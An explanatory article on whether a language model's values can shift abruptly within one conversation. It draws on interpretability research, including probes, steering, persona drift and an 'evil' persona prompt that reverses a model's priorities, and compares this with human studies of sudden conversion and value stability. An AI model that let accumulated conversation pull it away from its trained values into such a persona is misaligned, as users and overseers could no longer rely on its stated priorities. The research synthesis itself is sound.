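# Can a trained model's values shift abruptly within a single long interaction?

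## What it means for a model's values to shift in one conversation

A value shift in a language model is a change, during a single conversation, in the priorities that the model's replies express. An assistant that puts privacy above public safety in its first answer but reverses that order in its fortieth has shifted, at least on the surface, without any retraining. Developers spend much effort on giving an assistant a set character, but Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Assistant Axis* that this training ties a model only loosely to that character. They call movement away from it persona drift.

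Experiments can test whether such a shift can happen suddenly, but whether it counts as a change of *values* depends on what the word refers to. Researchers disagree about that because of how models produce replies.

### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern this computation, and they don't change afterward. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a sequence of 11 tokens takes 11 passes through the same weights, whether the user or the model wrote them.

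The context does change during a conversation. It is all the text the model can read when it writes its next reply: the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies. The model's earlier replies matter in a long exchange because a concession it makes at turn 3 is part of the input at turn 30.

As a model processes text, it computes large sets of intermediate numbers called activations. It stores some of them for every token and uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from the first hundred tokens to the computation at the next one. A model with fixed weights can therefore have a rich memory of the conversation so far.

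In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of books, code, forum threads and other documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting this text well requires modeling the people who appear in it, including their aims and manners, so that the model can continue a document in the voice of many characters. Post-training then adjusts the model's weights using dialogues between a user and one character, the Assistant, until the Assistant replies the way the developer wants. A persona is the character a model enacts in a given context, and the Assistant is the trained default.

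Text in the context can change a model's behaviour without any of this, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Marks and colleagues mention an early method for making a model that had only been through pre-training act as an assistant, which was to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The samples make a helpful continuation the most probable one, and the model stops acting as a helpful assistant when they are removed.

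Researchers can read a property from a model's activations with a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, and change the activations by steering. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe of the form s = Wh + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, W and b are numbers learned from labelled texts, and s is a list of ten scores, one for each of ten human values. Steering replaces h with h′ = h + αa, where a is the difference between the average activations for texts that express one value and texts that express its opposite, and α sets the strength and direction of the change.

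Steering can show whether a direction found by a probe affects the model's behavior. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks the open model Gemma-3-27B would choose. Steering along the probe's direction moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

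Like prompting, steering does not change the model's weights. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks prompting, steering and training by increasing effect and effort, and calls the results of prompting surprisingly good but unstable.

### Three things "its values" can mean

A model with fixed weights is a fixed function, p(reply | context), which gives the probability of every possible reply for every possible context. *LLM Persona Unlearning*, a 2026 paper on making unwanted characters hard to elicit, includes the weights in its notation, π_θ(y | x, c), where θ stands for the weights, x for the user's question, c for the system prompt and y for the reply. A conversation adds text to the right of the bar but does not change θ.

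In a hypothetical case, someone asks a model whether a town should put cameras in its parks. With nothing else in the context, the model answers yes 30% of the time. After twenty messages in which the user describes a series of assaults, it answers yes 80% of the time. Both figures were properties of the function from contexts to answers before the user typed a word, and the conversation changed only the input to that function.

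"The model's values" can refer to its trained disposition, meaning what it tends to do in each possible context. This disposition cannot change during a conversation, because changing it requires changing the weights. The nearest thing to an exception is a product that switches models partway through a conversation, a practice Beckmann and Butlin discuss, but this replaces one model's disposition with another's.

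A model's values can also mean the priorities of the persona active in the current context, as shown by its answers to many questions asked at the same point. These priorities can change a lot. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma a prompt that set up an "evil" persona and found that its preferences among tasks had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15). A probe trained on the Assistant scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points below them under the evil persona. Although the experiment compared two prompts rather than the start and end of a chat, a persona prompt and forty turns of conversation are both context to the model. The experiment shows that context can reverse a model's priorities without changing its weights, but it doesn't show how readily ordinary conversation does so.

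Last, the phrase can refer to a stance, the model's answer to one question at one moment. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes a shift in stance as p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c), where the model gets the same question x first with an empty context ∅ and then with an accumulated context c, and y is its answer. The park cameras are an example. A stance in this sense is a set of probabilities, so one changed answer is weak evidence of a shift, because the model may have drawn a less likely reply from the same distribution.

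*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure that its judgements reflect across diverse contexts. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models over 625 scenarios and treated each model's answers as a distribution with a centre and a width. The answers varied around a centre that resisted correction. For 11 of the 21 models presented in detail, the distribution was narrower than that of any national population in the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire study. On this definition, a model that leans toward security late in a chat has kept its values, and its answers are at one edge of a range it already had.

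This is partly right. We don't normally say that a person has new values because they answered differently in a bad mood. Models also differ from one another in ways that persist when the prompt changes. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models with each of five persona prompts and scored how closely the replies matched a set of values. The choice of model explained 21% of the variation. *Values in the Wild* (2025) found that in real conversations with Claude, a few values, mostly related to service and competence, recur across contexts, while many less common ones depend on the task.

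But the persona prompt explained the other 79% of the variation in the EigenBench test, so a definition that sets it aside leaves out most of what a user meets. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of context without assigning a persona. The study collected 1.2 million choices from five models and varied the writing task around the choice: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, or no task. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region against lives elsewhere, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the prompt had far smaller effects. When the models ranked countries, the most capable model was also the most sensitive to the task, so greater capability may not bring steadier preferences. Trhlik and colleagues prefer to describe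 a model as having a family of stances, each tied to a context.

It is also unclear whether the whole function can have values. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute values to the Assistant, as one does to a character in a novel, but risky to attribute them to the network that produces the character. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the bearer of mental states, partly because its behaviour varies too much across contexts to be described coherently. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference common to all personas and found no clear sign of one. However, Marks and colleagues do not rule out that the network behind the Assistant has aims of its own.

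The values a model expresses also seem to depend on context before it is trained to act as the Assistant. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that a version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B already expressed different values under different framings without instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Later training appears to calibrate that variation.

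If a model's values are the whole function from input to output, they cannot shift within a conversation, by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can measure how quickly a persona's priorities change as a conversation gets longer. Training determines that rate of change. A model whose priorities change abruptly after a certain kind of conversation was disposed to change that way from the start, and a developer who examined only short exchanges would have missed that disposition.

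### Values, attitudes and the circle

In psychology, *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) describes a value as a belief about a desirable goal. The belief is tied to emotion, applies across situations, and serves as a standard for judging actions, policies and people. People also give some values priority over others. Nearly every choice involves several values, and their relative importance guides what a person does.

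The theory has ten, and Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, gives each a central goal:

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | success by social standards |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | safety and stability |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others |
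| Tradition | respect for inherited customs |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature |

The values form a circle in which neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Broadly, openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism sits between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz cites samples from 67 nations in support of this structure, and *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) later divided the circle into 19 narrower values.

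An attitude is narrower than a value. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, define it as a person's general evaluation of some target, such as a politician, a law or a brand of coffee. One attitude usually draws on several values. Schwartz describes a European survey that asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People tended to agree less if they gave more weight to conformity and tradition, and more if they favored universalism and hedonism.

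If a model reverses its answer about park cameras, its stance has changed. If its evaluation of cameras reverses however the question is worded, its attitude has changed. A shift in values should appear across many unrelated questions, and Schwartz's circle predicts that if security gains weight, self-direction and stimulation should lose it. If a model's answers rise on both security and self-direction, we should first check for a simpler explanation, such as a growing tendency to agree with everything. Schwartz derived the circle from people, so we also need to check whether it fits models. Liscio and colleagues account for the opposition between values by computing A_t at each turn t, the probe's standardised score for one value minus its score for the opposed value, so that a general rise in both cancels out.

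The dispute about fixed functions resembles one in psychology over whether people store attitudes in memory or construct them whenever a question comes up. Tormala and Rucker report that the general view is that people store them, or at least can. A language model does some of both, since its weights store tendencies and it computes each reply from those weights and the context. In *The Dual Route to Value Change*, Bardi and Goodwin suggest that a person's values vary around a personal mean, more widely in some people than in others. They cite a study in which Chinese participants fluent in English gave individualistic values more weight when they filled in the questionnaire in English than in Chinese. Despite this context dependence, they still consider a person's value system generally stable. They define value change as a change in a value's importance, whether temporary or long-term.

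### Abrupt, gradual, lasting, reversible

Suppose a researcher measures a value score at every turn, sampling several answers each time to see how much the score normally varies. An abrupt shift is a change much larger than that variation that happens within one or a few turns. A gradual shift adds up over many turns, each changing the score too little to stand out. If repeated answers differ by about 0.1, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 between turns 6 and 7 is abrupt, while the same fall spread over twenty turns, at 0.03 a turn, is gradual.

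The repeated answers are essential. Zhang and colleagues asked two strong models to predict the emoji that went with a message, five times per message and with sampling randomness set low. The models still gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the messages. A researcher who collected only one answer per turn would see many jumps in data like that, and they would all be noise.

A shift is lasting to the extent that it persists after the pressure behind it stops. When an argument ends, a person is left with a changed memory, whereas a model still has the argument in its context. Persistence within a conversation therefore means that the score does not return to its earlier level after the topic changes, even though the old text remains in context. Liscio and colleagues followed ten-turn conversations and often found that effects that looked successful early later faded or reversed.

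Any such shift can be reversed by deleting the text that caused it, or by opening a new conversation if the product doesn't carry over notes from the old one. Either way, p(reply | context) returns to exactly what it was. A harder test of reversibility is to leave the text in place and apply pressure in the opposite direction. If undoing the shift takes more than removing its cause or applying equal opposing pressure, the system shows hysteresis, meaning that its behavior depends on the path it took.

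### How jumps can look like a slope

Averaging across conversations can completely hide an abrupt shift. If ten conversations each start with a value score of 1, and the score drops to 0 at turn 1 in the first, at turn 2 in the second, and so on up to the tenth, the average falls steadily by 0.1 per turn.

| After turn | Conversations at 1 | Conversations at 0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
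| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

The score in each conversation stays at its full value and then drops to zero in one turn. The average score after turn t is 1 − t/10, so anyone who saw only the average would wrongly report that each conversation's score fell gradually, by a tenth per turn.

Ten conversations that each lost a tenth per turn would produce the same average line. The spread between conversations distinguishes the two cases. After turn 5, the gradual conversations are all at 0.5, while the ones that jump are at either 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bardi and Goodwin draw a related distinction for people, between a change in a population's mean and changes within individuals.

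A value score usually combines answers to many questions, so within a single conversation it can change gradually even when each stance changes abruptly. If ten stances flip at ten different turns, for example, the combined score falls in small steps. The shift would look like a sudden change of values only if many stances flipped at the same turn.

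## People who report sudden and lasting changes of values

Some people report that their priorities changed within an hour, or even a minute, and never changed back. Psychologists have collected such accounts for more than a century. These accounts are the main evidence that human values can change suddenly, but in nearly all of them people are recalling, often years later, what they cared about before and after the event.

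### Conversion and its hidden preparation

William James, a founder of modern psychology, studied sudden religious conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He described each person as having a habitual centre of energy, the group of aims that drives most of what they do. In a conversion, religious aims move from the edge to that centre.

One of James's cases is S. H. Hadley, a homeless alcoholic who had pawned or sold everything he could to buy drink. On a Tuesday evening in a Harlem saloon, Hadley felt a great presence near him, swore off alcohol and had himself locked up. After five days of struggle, he knelt at a mission for drunkards, and his gloom gave way in a moment to a feeling of freedom. Hadley wrote that he had never wanted whiskey since.

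James explained such moments by preparation below awareness, which he compared to the way a forgotten name often comes back half an hour after we give up trying to recall it. He thought small changes could weaken a person's system of ideas while habit held it together. Then a new perception or an emotional shock breaks the system up, and the ideas settle into a new arrangement that tends to last. He thought that anyone without such activity below awareness could convert only gradually, the way people form new habits. On this account, a person can experience a sudden change that has been building slowly. The cusp model later expressed this idea mathematically.

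James also saw that people can learn from others how to convert. The psychologist Edwin Starbuck had found that conversions among young evangelicals usually happened between the ages of 14 and 17, and James attributed their form to suggestion and imitation. He therefore preferred to study isolated adult cases, where the convert had less of a pattern to copy.

### Quantum change

Ninety years after James's book, the psychologist William Miller set out to learn whether such changes happen to ordinary people. In *Quantum Change*, Miller and C'de Baca (2001) describe a transformation that is vivid, surprising, beneficial and permanent. They asked for people's stories in a local newspaper and received a great many replies. They interviewed 55 people, whose experiences had happened eleven years earlier on average.

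They published the survey results in 1994. Ilivitsky (2011), in *Making Sense of Sudden Personal Transformation*, collects the main figures:

| What people reported | Share of the 55 |
|---|---|
| The change was for the better | 96% |
| Their entire life had changed | 95% |
| The experience revealed an important truth | 87% |
| It came from something outside themselves | 76% |
| It lasted less than 24 hours | 64% |
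| It surprised or startled them | 58% |
| They were distressed or upset just before it | 56% |
| It happened during routine, everyday events | 46% |
| They had been expecting or hoping for something like it | 27% |

Some of these figures fit the definition badly. In the survey, 58% said the experience took them completely by surprise, compared with more than four in five in the 2001 book. Ilivitsky thinks the researchers were sometimes more enthusiastic about the idea than their data justified. The survey is also evidence against the common belief that a crisis always comes first, since 44% did not report distress just beforehand, although some of them may have been unhappy in the months or years before.

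Miller and C'de Baca sorted the experiences into two types. In the insight type, the person suddenly reaches a new understanding and feels completely certain of it, and this understanding tends to follow from their earlier life. In the mystical type, the person feels that something greater than themselves is acting on them. The two types are ends of a continuum, with most cases near one end or the other, and both seemed equally profound and lasting. Most mystical experiences fade within hours or days without leading to a quantum change, so the intensity of an experience is a poor guide to whether its effects will last.

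The most direct evidence about values comes from a ranking task that Miller describes in Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012). The researchers gave people a list of 50 values and asked which had mattered most to them before the experience and which mattered most after it. Spirituality rose from the bottom third to first place among men and third among women. Men gave much less weight to achievement, adventure, comfort, fame, fun, power and being respected. Women had ranked those low to begin with, and the values that fell most for them were fitting in, faithfulness to others, safety and self-control. Family stayed high for both, but rose among men and fell among women. Miller adds in his own summary of the research, also titled *Quantum Change*, that the participants were far more alike after the experience than before it.

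Spirituality is not one of Schwartz's ten values, but most of the others fit roughly on his circle. The values that became less important to men are adjacent, running from stimulation through hedonism and achievement to power. Those that became less important to women lie mostly in the next part of the circle, around security and conformity. Neighbouring values share a motive in Schwartz's theory, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if broad priorities had changed, rather than a set of unrelated attitudes.

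The change was less sudden than the rankings suggest. Miller reports that many people saw the event as the start of a process, which some felt was still going on more than a decade later. The sea captain John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", made several slaving voyages after his transforming experience, and his behaviour took much longer to change than his description of his own feelings.

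C'de Baca and Wilbourne interviewed 30 of the 55 again ten years later and published the results in 2004. According to Ilivitsky, 97% of them, or 29 people, felt that their changes had continued. None described going back to their old ways. Some remembered a single event that altered everything, while others saw the change as part of a lifelong process of growth. The other 25 had died, were ill, or had moved and could not be reached. Even if all 25 had reverted, the change lasted, by their own account, in at least 29 of the 55, or just over half.

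Jon Skalski and Sam Hardy of Brigham Young University later interviewed 14 people about profound, sudden and lasting changes. BYU News reports in *Psychologists* that they found participants through Craigslist ads in Illinois and Utah, and that the changes had happened an average of nine years earlier. Most participants could name the time of day when it happened. All had been under overwhelming stress, and most described a trusted person who was present. One, an entrepreneur whose businesses had failed, came to care more about his marriage and family than about success. Another had measured her worth by her grades and now measured it by the time she spent helping others. Both moved from achievement toward benevolence, on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. Skalski, like James, doubted that such changes are simply sudden. He compared them to water, which starts to boil at one moment but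 has been heating for some time.

### Converting and drifting

A person's values can also change greatly without a moment they would call a turning point. In the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described in *Opting* three ways someone's core beliefs and desires can change permanently.

Her first case, opting, is a deliberate choice. The person believes they have at least two real options, and that choosing between them will change who they are and can't be undone. Someone deciding whether to give up a throne for love is opting.

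Converts do not believe they have a choice. They know that their lives are about to change, but they feel compelled. They also come to see their previous life as wrong or wicked, whereas someone who opted may keep comparing their life with the option they turned down. The change need not be religious. In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, Ullmann-Margalit includes conversions to and from communism.

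People who drift don't believe they are making a big decision. They make one small decision after another, and only later can anyone see that the series determined the course of their lives. Ullmann-Margalit cites a study which found that many lawbreakers came to a life of crime this way. When a model's replies shift through many small concessions, the change looks the same from the outside.

The three differ in how the person sees the situation, so they can look much alike from outside. The person's view may also be mistaken. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that we find openly life-changing choices so hard to face that we sometimes arrange for one option to look inevitable, then experience our own choice as a conversion. If so, the feeling that a change came from outside, which 76% of Miller and C'de Baca's participants reported, doesn't show that it did.

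She was mainly interested in whether anyone can make such a choice rationally when it will replace the values they would use to judge it. Oxford University Press (2021) describes her as one of the first to identify this problem, before the philosopher L. A. Paul made it well known as transformative choice. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, disputes that such choices create special difficulties for the theory of rational choice when an event after the choice causes the transformation. That dispute does not affect the difference between converting and drifting.

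### How far to trust the reports

People whose values changed gradually would rarely answer an advertisement asking for stories of sudden transformation. People whose transformation wore off would have little reason to answer either, and Skalski and Hardy sought only lasting changes. So the permanence that both studies found is partly a result of how participants were recruited, and we can't estimate from either study what share of all value change is sudden.

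It is also unclear how common these experiences are. Miller found it easy to recruit people, but Skalski and Hardy's search was difficult, according to BYU News. In *Critical transitions in belief and identity*, Marghetis, Changaran Kumarath and Schille-Hudson (2022) surveyed people about sudden transformations in morality, aesthetics, science, religion, politics, social life and mental health. They found these transformations "surprisingly widespread", but their one-page report gives no sample size or rate. Larger transformations were associated with changes in a person's social network and in how much their beliefs conflicted. The researchers suggest that new friends or challenging beliefs could trigger a transformation, but the same association would appear if people changed their friends after changing their minds.

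Ilivitsky cites a 1991 poll in which more than a third of Americans claimed to have been born again. But researchers now agree that many religious conversions take months or years, so polls like this one don't show whether people's values changed suddenly.

A more serious problem is that Miller and C'de Baca's participants ranked their "before" values from memory, about eleven years after the reported change. Most remembered the day itself vividly, but they may not have remembered their earlier priorities accurately. Ullmann-Margalit's account gives a reason to expect bias, since converts come to see their old lives as wrong. A man who now puts spirituality first may remember himself as more worldly than he was. The orderly pattern on Schwartz's circle could therefore come from a real change or from a shared idea of what people are like before such a change. Ilivitsky also points out that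 the researchers did not report how reliable the ranking task was. Experiments on models can avoid relying on memory by asking the model the same questions before and after a conversation.

Some evidence suggests that participants had not simply learned a script. In an interview with Peat (2022) for *Leaving 'bah humbug' behind*, Miller recalled that most of them had told nobody about the experience, or only one or two people, and were fascinated to learn that it happened to others. They therefore had little chance to polish the story for an audience, though they could still have taken its outline from religion or fiction, as James suspected of young converts.

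People can remember a change accurately and still be wrong about its cause. Ilivitsky raises the psychologist Roy Baumeister's point that people may attribute a personal change to a chance event when the change would have happened anyway. She replies that checking this is not feasible, and is unnecessary for research on how people experience change. That is a fair defence of her own study, which asked three people to explain their transformations, but it leaves open whether the event caused the change. Miller makes a similar defence of the quantum change research, which he designed only to describe what happened before, during and after these experiences. A better test would be hard to run, because it would be unethical to induce profound and permanent changes in volunteers, and nobody knows in advance whom to follow.

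Researchers have tracked narrower changes as they happened. Ilivitsky cites a study of untreated people with depression in which 60% showed sudden improvements. Ilivitsky also cites a study of alcoholism that followed people after they decided to quit. Those who had decided because of an abrupt experience, such as hitting rock bottom, were twice as likely to be free of problem drinking at follow-up as those who had weighed the pros and cons. These results make abrupt and lasting change in people more plausible, but they concern symptoms and drinking, and a person can stop drinking without reordering their values.

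People may also overestimate the size of a change when it crosses from one side of an issue to the other. Bechler, Tormala and Rucker tested this in 2019 in six main experiments and several smaller ones, with 2,880 people in total. *A categorical perspective on attitudes* (Bechler, 2021) reports that people judged a shift from negative to positive as larger than an equal shift that stayed on one side. On a scale from −3 to +3, for example, a move from −1 to +1 seems bigger than a move from +1 to +3. A change of side seems larger because it is easier to detect and understand. The experiments were about attitudes, but a person who recalls going from "against" to "for" may overestimate their own change in the same way.

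However, Bechler, Tormala and Rucker later examined 3,128 online participants and 321,876 online reviews, and found that behaviour differs more between attitudes just below and just above neutral than between moderate and extreme attitudes on the same side. If the same pattern holds for one person over time, a small shift across neutral could produce a large change in what they do.

People can misread a model's answers in the same way. Suppose a model's chance of favouring cameras in parks rises from 45% to 55% during a chat. Its most likely answer switches from no to yes, which looks like a reversal. A rise from 60% to 70% is also a shift of ten percentage points, but it would leave the most likely answer unchanged.

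## How lasting and how resistant human values and attitudes are

Accounts of sudden transformation rely on people's memories of their earlier priorities, which may be wrong. Surveys that ask the same people the same questions years apart avoid this problem, and most find slow change. Experiments can also show how far people's values and attitudes shift under pressure and whether the shift lasts.

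### Values measured years apart

Researchers usually measure stability by correlating two surveys of the same group. The correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank in how much they care about a value, and near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. It doesn't show changes that everyone shares, so if the whole group came to care more about security by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

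Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, surveyed four groups twice. Among school pupils and university students, surveyed three months to a year apart, the correlations between the two surveys for Schwartz's ten values ranged from 0.48 to 0.76. Among 135 Australian adults, surveyed two years apart, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.58. The changes mostly followed Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values tending to move together and opposed ones in opposite directions. Adults who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed more, and upheaval was more closely related to change than age was. But the correlation between upheaval and change was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed.

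The longest record of the separate values comes from the Netherlands, where Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020 for *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*. The average correlation was 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

The correlation over twelve years (0.44) is only slightly lower than the correlation between neighbouring surveys (0.53). If every change between surveys had been real and had built on the last, the correlation after six steps would have been 0.53⁶, or about 0.02. Most of the disagreement between neighbouring surveys was therefore noise or passing fluctuation. If this noise was constant and lasting change went on at a steady rate, the twelve-year correlation without the noise would be about 0.8. This rough estimate fits Bardi and Goodwin's suggestion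 that people vary around a personal mean.

Young adults change most. In the Dutch study, the twelve-year correlation was 0.34 for Millennials and 0.47 for Baby-boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) examined two German surveys lasting 18 and 26 years and found that all values were still changing up to age 40. As people got older, they gave more weight to self-transcendence and conservation and less to self-enhancement.

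In sharp contrast to the other results, *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife* reports correlations of only 0.13 to 0.23 in a nine-year study of middle-aged adults, and found no link between changes in values and life events. It used a different questionnaire, the List of Values. A noisier questionnaire could produce correlations that low even if people's values held steady, so any stability estimate depends partly on the questionnaire used.

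### Two routes to a changed value

Bardi and Goodwin proposed a model of value change that separates the initial change from its preservation, with an automatic and an effortful route through both stages.

On the automatic route, something in the surroundings brings a value to mind, and the value influences the person's response. The person doesn't resist because they don't notice this happening. On the effortful route, an event makes the person think about a value and question it. They can then reject the challenge, and may do so at once if the value is central to who they are.

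By either route, a single event usually changes values only temporarily. People rarely think about their values, so the old ones soon go back to guiding what they notice and do. A lasting change normally needs the same cue or challenge repeatedly. But Bardi and Goodwin allow that a single challenge can be enough if the person thinks it through at length and connects it to many parts of their life. The quantum changes that people report would have to happen this way.

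They list five things that set the process going:

| Facilitator | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | A cue brings a value to mind | UK students who imagined having a child gave more weight to self-transcendence |
| Adaptation | A new situation rewards some values and frustrates others | Employees whose jobs required independent work were more self-directed ten years later |
| Identification | People take on the values of a group they join | New employees' values changed as they spent time with mentors |
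| Consistency maintenance | People adjust a value to fit their self-image or their own behaviour | Students who argue for a view they don't hold may persuade themselves |
| Direct persuasion | Someone argues for a value | Media campaigns and school programmes |

Bardi and Goodwin expect direct persuasion to account for little value change because people resist it. They expect it to work best on values a person holds weakly or already considers important. Their evidence for priming is weaker than their evidence for adaptation. The priming experiments compared different groups of people rather than the same people before and after, and psychologists have since failed to replicate several well-known priming results of other kinds.

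The attacks of September 11, 2001 show that a strong cue can change values temporarily. Researchers compared matched groups of Finnish pupils and students from before and after the attacks. The later groups gave more importance to security and less to stimulation, which is opposite security in the circle of values. Bardi and colleagues report that security later returned to its earlier level. A survey taken only in the weeks after the attacks would have seemed to show a lasting change in priorities.

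### Political attitudes that lasted for decades

The best-known evidence that a changed attitude can last comes from Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb began teaching there in 1934, when most students came from wealthy, conservative families and the Depression had made radical reform a common topic. Converse, in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, describes how Newcomb tracked the students' political views through their college years. The students became steadily more liberal, and those most involved in college life and most respected by their peers changed the most.

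Newcomb found the same women again around 1960. Their views had stayed stable, and those who had become liberal at college had kept their new views as well as those who had arrived liberal had kept theirs. In the 1980s, researchers returned to the women, hoping to reach about 400 of them, according to Grantome, and again found that the attitudes had largely persisted. So an attitude acquired over a few years can last as long as one from childhood. The change was gradual, though, and the women lived under the college's influence for up to four years.

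Political views are stable in other groups too. Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, used four surveys of 1,272 Americans between 1940 and 1977. Party loyalty and ideology correlated at about 0.80 from one survey to the next and 0.65 over all 37 years. These figures are higher than the Dutch ones for values, even though psychologists expect values to be steadier than attitudes. However, Henry and Sears (2009) call party loyalty one of the most stable attitudes in long-running surveys, so it is not a typical attitude. The sample was also unusual, because the study had selected its members as children for high intelligence.

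None of this shows that the attitudes could have withstood an attack. Sears (1990) argued in *Whither Political Socialization Research?* that an attitude changes when the pressure on it exceeds its resistance, so a stable attitude may be strong or may never have been under pressure. Newcomb thought that many Bennington women stayed liberal partly because they had chosen liberal husbands and friends.

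The same difficulty arises in *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989), which compared 212 volunteers who went to Mississippi for the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights campaign with 118 people who applied but did not go. The two groups' applications were similar on many measures. Years later, those who went were more politically active, and the most active were those who had kept in touch with other volunteers. Continued contact may have preserved the change, or the people who changed most may have wanted to stay in contact.

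### Experiments with a follow-up

An experiment can show what caused a change in attitude, and a later measurement can show how much of the change remains. One of the earliest such experiments, reported in *The Effect of Motion Pictures on the Social Attitudes*, had schoolchildren in Mendota, Illinois, rate the seriousness of various crimes a week before they saw the gambling film *Street of Chance*, the day after, and five months later. Their view of gamblers had changed markedly the day after the film. Five months later it had returned part of the way, but the film's effect was still visible.

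The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change values themselves. In his self-confrontation method, students at Michigan State University ranked a list of values, then saw that other students had, on average, put freedom near the top and equality much lower. Rokeach told the participants he thought this meant that students cared a great deal about their own freedom and less about other people's. Those who saw the same pattern in their own rankings were often dissatisfied with themselves, and many moved equality up. Rokeach reported that the change was still measurable 15 to 17 months later.

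If that result is right, a session of less than an hour changed a broad value for more than a year. The method's success seems to depend on the feedback given and the direction of the change. McLellan tested one version with all three kinds of feedback and three versions that each left one out. Feedback about the participant's own rankings appeared unnecessary, since people already know what they prefer, but the versions missing either of the other kinds failed to change the rankings of equality or freedom. Rokeach also encouraged students to care more about equality, which fit how they already wanted to see themselves. The method may therefore have brought their rankings into line with that self-image, and it might fail to make people care less about equality.

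More recent studies have looked at conversations. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) report a randomised trial in South Florida in which 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters at their doors. In one group, the canvasser spent about ten minutes encouraging the voter to recall being judged for being different and to relate that to the experience of transgender people. In the other group, they talked about recycling. Prejudice in the first group fell by more than Americans' prejudice against gay people fell, on average, between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still there three months later.

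In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study similar to this trial, about canvassing on same-sex marriage, then retracted it after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found that its data looked fabricated. Their own trial gave the method its first sound support. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman published three larger experiments with 6,869 voters in total. In the first, conversations that exchanged personal stories without judgement reduced hostile attitudes toward immigrants for at least four months, while conversations with arguments alone had no effect. But the effect was small, at 0.08 standard deviations, which would move a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

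Arguments worked better against conspiracy theories. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then spent three rounds answering those reasons. A control group talked with it about something else. Belief fell by about 20% on average in the treated group, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later. It also appeared among people who said the belief was important to them.

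That is a large effect for this field. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that about half of the methods it examined relied on priming, and that their effects were mostly small. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the dialogues work even when participants think they are talking to a human, so the effect does not seem to come from deference to a machine. Still, a fall of 20% would take someone from 80% confidence to 64%, so many participants went on believing. Conspiracy theories are also claims about facts, and someone can stop believing that the government staged an attack without changing how much they value security or freedom.

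### What makes an attitude resistant

The persuasion researchers Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick call an attitude strong if it lasts, resists attack, and influences how a person thinks and acts. Because resistance is part of this definition, calling an attitude strong doesn't explain why it resists. Researchers therefore look for features they can measure before the attitude is challenged, such as how important it is to the person, how certain they are of it, how much they know about the subject, and how quickly the attitude comes to mind.

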